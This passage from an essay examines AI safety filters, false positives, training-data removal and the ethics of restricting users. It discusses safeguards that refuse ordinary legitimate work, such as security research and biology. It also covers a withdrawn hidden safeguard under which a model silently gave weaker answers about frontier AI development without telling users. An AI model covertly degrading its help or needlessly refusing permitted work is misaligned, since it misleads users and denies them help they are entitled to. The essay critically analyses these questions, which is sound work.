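Safe completions leave some legitimate users worse off. GPT-5 withheld the technical details that o3 had given in answer to the neutral fireworks question, so a licensed technician would now get less help. But someone who asks a harmless question in alarming words should get more help, so the security students whom models refused more often for using words such as "exploit" might benefit.

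GPT-5 told the user what it was leaving out. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people preferred partial answers to refusals, but they weren't told what had been left out, so partial answers that disclose this may be less popular. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a smaller change, in which a model refuses the same requests but gives more explanation and constructive alternatives.

A partial answer works best when the danger is in the details and an overview is still useful. It helps a programmer less, because they need code that runs. Fallback can provide complete code, but it protects people only if the weaker model is safe enough. Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered consistently across Anthropic's hacking tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. Replacing Opus 4.8 with a more capable fallback model would improve the answers that wrongly blocked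 users receive, but it would also give more help to users who were rightly blocked.

### Keeping the hazard out of the model

Rose asked for less evidence to justify removing a harmful exposure than to justify adding a protective measure. Quitting smoking or reducing air pollution brings people closer to normal conditions, which he presumed to be safe. Drugs, immunisation and even jogging leave the cause of the disease in place and add something new.

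Classifiers, fallback and partial answers are all additions in this sense, because the model keeps its dangerous abilities. By Rose's reasoning, a company using them should have to show that the side effects are acceptable, which would include publishing false positive rates for the people most affected. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training comes closer to removing the exposure.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, so anyone could run the model without any filters Moonshot added. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained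 without this precaution.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a model launch. The two scores suggest that the removal gave fairly little protection. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so leaving material out at that stage couldn't erase what K3 already knew.

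The benefit also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. After the removal, an attacker choosing between the two models by this score would pick DeepSeek's. The removal therefore denied attackers at most the 4.8 points between DeepSeek's score and Kimi's original 90.5%, unless DeepSeek's model was harder for them to use for some other reason.

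Rose's presumption of safety is hard to apply here. Smokers lose little of medical value by giving up cigarettes, but material about cyberattacks also teaches people how to defend against them. A security team that needs a working exploit faces the same 9.5-point loss as a criminal. The team can't regain the ability by showing identification, because the model itself lacks it. Moonshot could, however, in principle offer the unrestricted version to defenders it had checked.

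In return, removal spares users a filter's false positives and interruptions, and nobody has to let the company store their conversations. Ordinary programmers seem to have lost little. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But the unrestricted version might have scored higher. Moonshot would have to publish coding results for both versions, as it did for hacking, to show whether removal hurt coding performance.

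## Justifying a restriction to people who gain little from it

A filter will always block some harmless people to protect strangers, however precise it becomes. Those people can fairly ask why they should accept this. Their question is a version of an old one in moral philosophy: may a company or government impose small burdens on many people to spare a few from grave harm?

### Adding up burdens or answering each person

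One answer is to add up all the burdens and benefits and choose the option with the best total, as the break-even test for false positives did. Everybody counts equally, but enough trivial burdens can outweigh any harm. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which Jones, a worker in a television transmitter room, is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If we add up their annoyance, a large enough audience could justify leaving Jones there.

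Scanlon's alternative, contractualism, holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that no one could reasonably reject. On a common reading, this means comparing complaints one person at a time. Jones has a stronger complaint than any single football fan, so his complaint prevails no matter how many fans there are.

Whether this favours AI filters depends on when the comparison takes place. Philosophers call a comparison "ex post" if it looks at how each person ends up. That seems to favour filters, since a blocked user resembles a football fan and the victim of a biological attack is even worse off than Jones. An "ex ante" comparison looks at each person's prospects beforehand. It favours filters less clearly, because Jones is certainly in pain, while each person a filter protects has only a minute chance of ever needing it.

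### One filter judged three ways

Suppose 1 million of a country's 100 million people use an AI model. A filter wastes an hour of each user's time every year and prevents one death a year, which could be anyone's. The person who would have died loses 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. Suppose also that an hour of blocked requests is a hundredth as bad as losing an hour of life. Each user's yearly burden is then equivalent to dying 36 seconds sooner.

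| Method | Burden of the filter | Harm without the filter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything up | 10,000 hours in total | 350,000 hours in total | Keep it |
| Compare individuals ex ante | 23 seconds for each user | 13 seconds for each non-user | Drop it |
| Compare individuals ex post | 36 seconds for each user | 350,000 hours for one person | Keep it |

In the ex ante comparison, a one in 100 million chance of losing 40 years shortens each person's expected life by about 13 seconds. The filter saves users those 13 seconds too, which leaves each of them with a net loss of 23 seconds. A user therefore has a stronger complaint against the filter than any non-user has against dropping it. This is less callous than it sounds, because, as Kelleher (2013) points out in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, driving to the shop for a cupcake can be rational even though it carries a tiny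 risk of death.

Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that neither standpoint gives contractualists what they want. People who know only their prospects (the ex ante standpoint) will usually prefer the rule with the best expected results, which amounts to adding up gains and losses across people. If people know how things will turn out for them, somebody can reject almost any useful activity, such as building a bridge, because it will kill them. Fried's point about prospects assumes that the chances of gaining and losing are spread fairly evenly. In the example, users bear the whole burden, so adding up and the ex ante comparison disagree.

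Philosophers disagree about the ex ante approach. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that it captures many intuitions about Rose's cases, in which saving the greater number conflicts with saving those most at risk, but concludes that it may not fit all our moral intuitions. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, thinks contractualists would find its implications very hard to accept, and favours judging ex post. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

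### Doomed victims and unlucky ones

Steuwer proposes another way to decide whose complaint to discount, using thought experiments adapted from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it, but either Bob Johnson of Florida will lose a leg or exactly one of 40 million Californians will die. In one version, a dust cloud will kill the only Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. In another, a roulette wheel in the sky will pick the victim at random.

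Any named Californian seems to face the same one in 40 million risk in both versions. But in the dust version, somebody is already doomed, even though nobody knows who. Steuwer thinks that person has a full complaint against dying, which outweighs Johnson's complaint against losing a leg. In the roulette version, nobody is doomed until the wheel stops, so on Steuwer's view each Californian has only a tiny complaint and the government may spare Johnson's leg. Otsuka disagrees about the roulette version and would sacrifice the leg in both.

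Steuwer doesn't discuss AI, but the distinction is relevant to judging different safeguards. Some people using a chatbot may already be in serious danger of suicide, and the company can't tell which. They resemble the Californian with the predisposition, so on Steuwer's view their complaints deserve far more weight than an average user's risk suggests. A future biological attack would most likely come from a plot that nobody has formed yet, so its victims are more like the people under the wheel.

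Comparing individuals is especially problematic for catastrophes. Steuwer imagines a gas that has a one in 40 million chance of killing every Californian. The expected number of deaths is one, but even the worst-off Californian can complain only of a one in 40 million risk. An ex post comparison that discounts complaints for improbability would count this risk as trivial.

The same thing happens to the invented filter if, instead of preventing one certain death each year, it prevents a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. The strongest complaint against dropping it shrinks from 350,000 hours to 35, which still easily outweighs a user's 36 seconds. If it prevents a one in 100 million chance that everyone dies, the strongest complaint is only 13 seconds, so this method no longer justifies the filter. All three versions prevent one expected death. The method therefore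 gives the least protection against the rarest and largest disasters, which companies cite to justify their strictest filters.

### Why small chances of death still count

Kelleher argues that prevention's small benefit to each person is no reason to give it less priority than treatment. He starts from an example by Tony Hope, in which rescuers try to save a trapped miner. In a party of 100, each rescuer has a one in 1,000 chance of dying. In a party of 100,000, each has a one in 10,000 chance, so everyone who has decided to help would prefer the larger party. But the larger party can expect to lose ten rescuers to save one miner.

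Hope concludes that the small size of each person's risk is a distraction. Kelleher finds gaps in the analogy between rescuers and people who go without a preventive drug. For example, rescuers take on a new danger, while people who go without the drug are left with a danger they already had. He therefore looks for other arguments that might favour treating the person in immediate danger.

The best of these examples comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels. In it, Alice will die unless she gets all five available tablets, and five other people each have a one in five chance of dying unless they get one tablet. Daniels would save Alice because her risk is so concentrated. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler reply that whoever would die among the five is just as real as Alice. Kelleher agrees with Daniels that Alice has the strongest individual claim, but doubts that this should decide who gets the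 tablets.

Kelleher argues from a case with two automated firing squads. One will shoot a single known prisoner, and the other will shoot one of 1,000 prisoners, chosen at random. If there is time to stop only one squad, Kelleher sees no reason to prefer stopping the first, although its prisoner has a far stronger individual claim than anyone facing the second. He is unsure how much to rely on this intuition, but he, Daniels, and Brock and Wikler all favour prevention when it would save more lives than treatment.

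An AI filter is usually easier to justify, because the identifiable person it restricts loses an answer rather than their life. Steuwer rejects the view that small risks of death should add up while annoyances should not, because sparing a million people an interruption to their football match matters more than removing a one in 40 million risk of death from one person. A defensible rule would have to give weight to the number of people at risk when the combined danger is grave, without automatically giving priority to either trivial annoyances or trivial risks.

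### Users who lose a great deal

The hypothetical filter wastes an hour for each of a million users. If the same million hours fell on 1,000 specialists, each would lose 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Adding up the losses gives the same total, but the strongest individual complaint is 1,000 times as large, and probably larger still, because losing the use of a professional tool is worse than a long series of minor annoyances.

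A company can't answer such a person by quoting the average user's experience. It might instead offer a verified exemption, a better fallback model, or compensation. Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that when a risky activity greatly benefits society but severely harms some people, what society owes them depends on which contractualist view of risk is right. A filter is a precaution rather than a risky activity, but it can also impose heavy losses on a few people for everyone else's benefit. An honest biologist loses even more if the company charges for a request that the filter blocks.

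Safeguards also block some work that protects other people. When they held up Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in, the delay may have affected everyone who relied on the company's systems. If a filter delays a medical treatment, patients may die. A company then has to weigh the grave harms a filter may prevent against those it may cause. Describing the filter as a small inconvenience to users leaves out the most serious harm, which falls on other people.

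### Protecting strangers and protecting users from themselves

Liberal political thought has long treated harm to others as the best reason for restricting an adult. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that preventing such harm was the only purpose that could justify forcing a competent adult to do something against their will. One reason is that adults can accept risks to themselves but not on a stranger's behalf. A user who says "I know what I'm doing" therefore has a serious objection to a safeguard meant to protect that user, but not to a weapons filter, which protects other people. An honest biologist can still object to how broad the filter is.

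Thompson (2016), in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, argues that in the cases Rose had in mind, the burdens and benefits of a measure fall on the same people. Adopting it therefore involves a trade-off within each person's life, not a sacrifice by some people for others. Thompson concludes that governments can sometimes be justified in not adopting such measures. If a typical adult expects to lose more than they gain, a large total benefit is not enough to justify the measure to them.

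Thompson's argument only partly fits a safeguard for distress. It works best for people who can't tell whether they will need the protection. But some users gain from this safeguard and others lose, and a novelist who wants help with a bleak scene may be at much lower risk than a person in crisis. The case for stepping in is also stronger when the user is a child, or when someone in acute distress may later be glad that the chatbot did not help them carry out a plan.

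Another objection is that adults can look after themselves. Kelleher discusses this using the example of cholesterol drugs, since many people could use diet and exercise instead. He replies that an individual can rationally ignore a tiny risk, so the deaths will probably happen unless somebody steps in. He also warns that deciding who could have helped themselves invites moralising.

Kelleher's reply supports turning on a chatbot's protections by default more than it supports making them compulsory. An adult could turn them off. A person in crisis might do so too, but a short waiting period before the change took effect would reduce that danger. Offering this choice makes no sense for a weapons filter, because the filter protects people other than the user who would turn it off.

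### Conditions for a fair restriction

A restriction can be right in principle and still lack legitimacy. A rule is legitimate when the people subject to it judge that whoever set it had the right to do so and did so fairly. In 2002 the American ethicist James Childress and colleagues proposed five conditions for public health measures that override people's liberty or other moral claims. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin had earlier asked how private health insurers could fairly refuse to pay for treatments, and their answer emphasised procedure, including a right to challenge decisions. Insurers are closely comparable to AI companies because both are private organisations that deny people things they want and profit from the arrangement.

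| Condition | What it would require of an AI company |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The safeguard is likely to reduce the harm |
| Proportionality | The benefits outweigh the burdens |
| Necessity | The company can't reach the same goal without restricting people |
| Least infringement | Of the restrictions that would work, the company picks the mildest |
| Public justification | The company explains its reasons to the people affected |
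| Appeal and revision | Users can challenge a decision, and the company revises rules in light of new evidence |

In 2007 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published an "intervention ladder" that ranks measures by how intrusive they are. The lowest rung is doing nothing or only monitoring. Above it are giving information, enabling choices, changing defaults, using incentives and disincentives, restricting choice, and finally eliminating it. Higher rungs need stronger reasons. A warning about an AI answer would be near the bottom, fallback near the top, and a refusal with no alternative at the top.

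### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic unintentionally tested these conditions in June 2026. In one passage of the 319-page system card for Fable 5, the company disclosed that it would limit, without telling users, the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic's methods could include altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations while it worked, or making small changes to its weights.

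Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply a heavy burden for those organisations. If they used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the restriction would weaken responses to about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they used it ten times as much, the share would be about 3%.

The stated purpose was to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged it was "uncertain about the severity of these risks". Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also work against people willing to break those terms. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the main targets were foreign adversaries, who care little about terms of service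 or account bans.

Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) gives Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. If users can see when a safeguard triggers, attackers can keep changing their requests until it no longer does. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed a hidden one could be narrower, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

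The backlash began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collects objections from several directions:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
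- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.
- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, said it would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use openly announced filters for biology and hacking, even frustrating ones. He objected that the company was misleading its users, and he worried that a future model might silently manipulate a workplace it classified as unsafe.

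Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days, apologised, and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Requests flagged by the safeguard now get the same visible fallback or refusal as those caught by the biology and hacking filters.

### How the hidden safeguard fares against the conditions

Secrecy made the safeguard more effective, because an attacker learns less from a weak answer than from a notice. But Anthropic gave up part of this advantage by describing the safeguard in the public system card. A rival laboratory that read it could have compared Fable 5's answers with another model's.

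Whether the hidden version was the mildest that would work depends on how one measures mildness. It was meant to affect fewer people than a visible filter would, but each of them stood to lose more because they wouldn't know to reword the request, use another model or check the answer. It would also have looked milder than it was on the Nuffield Council's ladder, since users still seemed to receive the help they had chosen.

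Anthropic's public explanation was also incomplete. The company disclosed the safeguard in the system card but did not tell affected users when it was acting on their requests. Those users therefore could not appeal or report false positives, which left outsiders little way to test the company's claim that there would be very few.

The reaction to Fable 5 also suggests that the preference for partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment may not last once users learn that something was held back.

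Making the safeguard visible fixed most of these procedural faults but didn't settle whether its purpose was legitimate. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop restrictions on AI development altogether. Mowshowitz thinks a company may reasonably stop customers from using its product to build a competitor. But that is an ordinary commercial reason, with less moral weight than preventing deaths. If Anthropic justifies the restriction as preventing harm to third parties, it has to show that slowing its rivals protects the public as well as its own lead.

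### What visibility costs

Being open with users about each fallback also lets attackers see which wording failed, so the company needs a wider safety margin to catch rewordings. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

Mowshowitz thinks this is justified. He compares a hidden safeguard that acts on 0.03% of requests with an open one that acts on 0.3%. If secrecy leaves people worrying about 3% of their requests, the open version does less damage, because its users know when it has acted and still get an answer from Opus. The 3% is a guess, but many people who responded online were confident that the true rate was far higher than Anthropic's estimate, and anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning had a reason to suspect sabotage.

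He also notes that every AI company restrains its models in ways users can't see, such as by training them to avoid sexual or violent content. Nobody could list everything that training has discouraged, so companies can't disclose every restraint. But it seems reasonable to demand that a company tell users when it deliberately weakens an answer to their particular request.

Notice also makes an appeal possible, and the right kind of appeal depends on what the user lost. If one question is blocked, a formal appeal would take longer than rewording the question. A simple way to report the mistake would be enough, provided the company publishes how many reports it receives and what it changes as a result. Someone who loses an account, or is turned down for trusted access to a whole field of work, needs written reasons and a reviewer who didn't make the original decision.

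Preferably, that reviewer would work outside the AI company. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people whose posts are removed or accounts suspended by online platforms can take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions aren't binding. A similar body could hear complaints about AI accounts. It would need confidential access to the company's evidence, because showing attackers exactly how they were detected would help them return.

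### Who should set the rules

Customers who dislike a company's restrictions can usually leave, which makes those restrictions easier to justify than a law that nobody can escape. Mowshowitz points out that nobody had to use Fable 5 and that Opus 4.8 remained available under the same conditions as before.

But leaving helps only users who know that a safeguard has affected them, and it helps little if every leading company blocks the same work. It also does nothing for the strangers a weapons filter protects, who are often not customers. Competition for dissatisfied users, such as those Joseph Perla described to Axios, could therefore push companies to weaken protections even if most of the public would prefer stronger ones.

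In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. This strong support for caution isn't consent to a particular filter, because the question didn't mention blocked medical questions, stored conversations or identity checks. Support would probably have been lower if it had, as it is for the more intrusive public health measures. Pollsters would learn more by asking people how many wrongly blocked requests a month they would accept for a stated reduction in risk, and who should make that decision.

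There is a good case for leaving the details to companies, which know what their models can do, see attempted attacks as they happen, and can correct a mistake in days, as Anthropic did here. A law that specified how a classifier should work might be out of date before it took effect. Mowshowitz accepts that fixed thresholds can force a company into pointless precautions, which make safety less popular. But a binding rule is meant to make a company do what it would rather avoid at the time, and he notes that without fixed thresholds, the public has to trust the company's judgement under pressure.

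The hidden safeguard also shows why that trust has limits. Anthropic decided how dangerous its competitors' research was, restricted it, and stood to benefit if it slowed down. Its concern may have been sincere, but nobody should be the only judge of a rule that holds back their rivals. Public rules could also apply to every company at once, so that companies that take precautions would not lose customers to those that don't, and would give people who never use AI some influence through the governments they elect.

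Existing law does only part of this. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both focus on how developers assess, reduce and report severe risks. They don't set an acceptable rate of false positives or give a biologist who is blocked a right to an exemption.

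Governments can also restrict people clumsily. The American order to withdraw Fable 5 took the model away from every user for almost three weeks, including the great majority whose requests had never triggered a classifier. A government restriction should therefore have to be necessary, proportionate and open to appeal, just like a private one.

It would be sensible for public authorities to decide which harms are serious enough to justify restricting everyone, and for companies to design the safeguards. The authorities could also require companies to notify affected users, let them appeal, and report false positive rates separately for the occupations most affected. Independent auditors could check those rates against real traffic and keep the examples private, since publishing them would teach attackers how to get past the filter.
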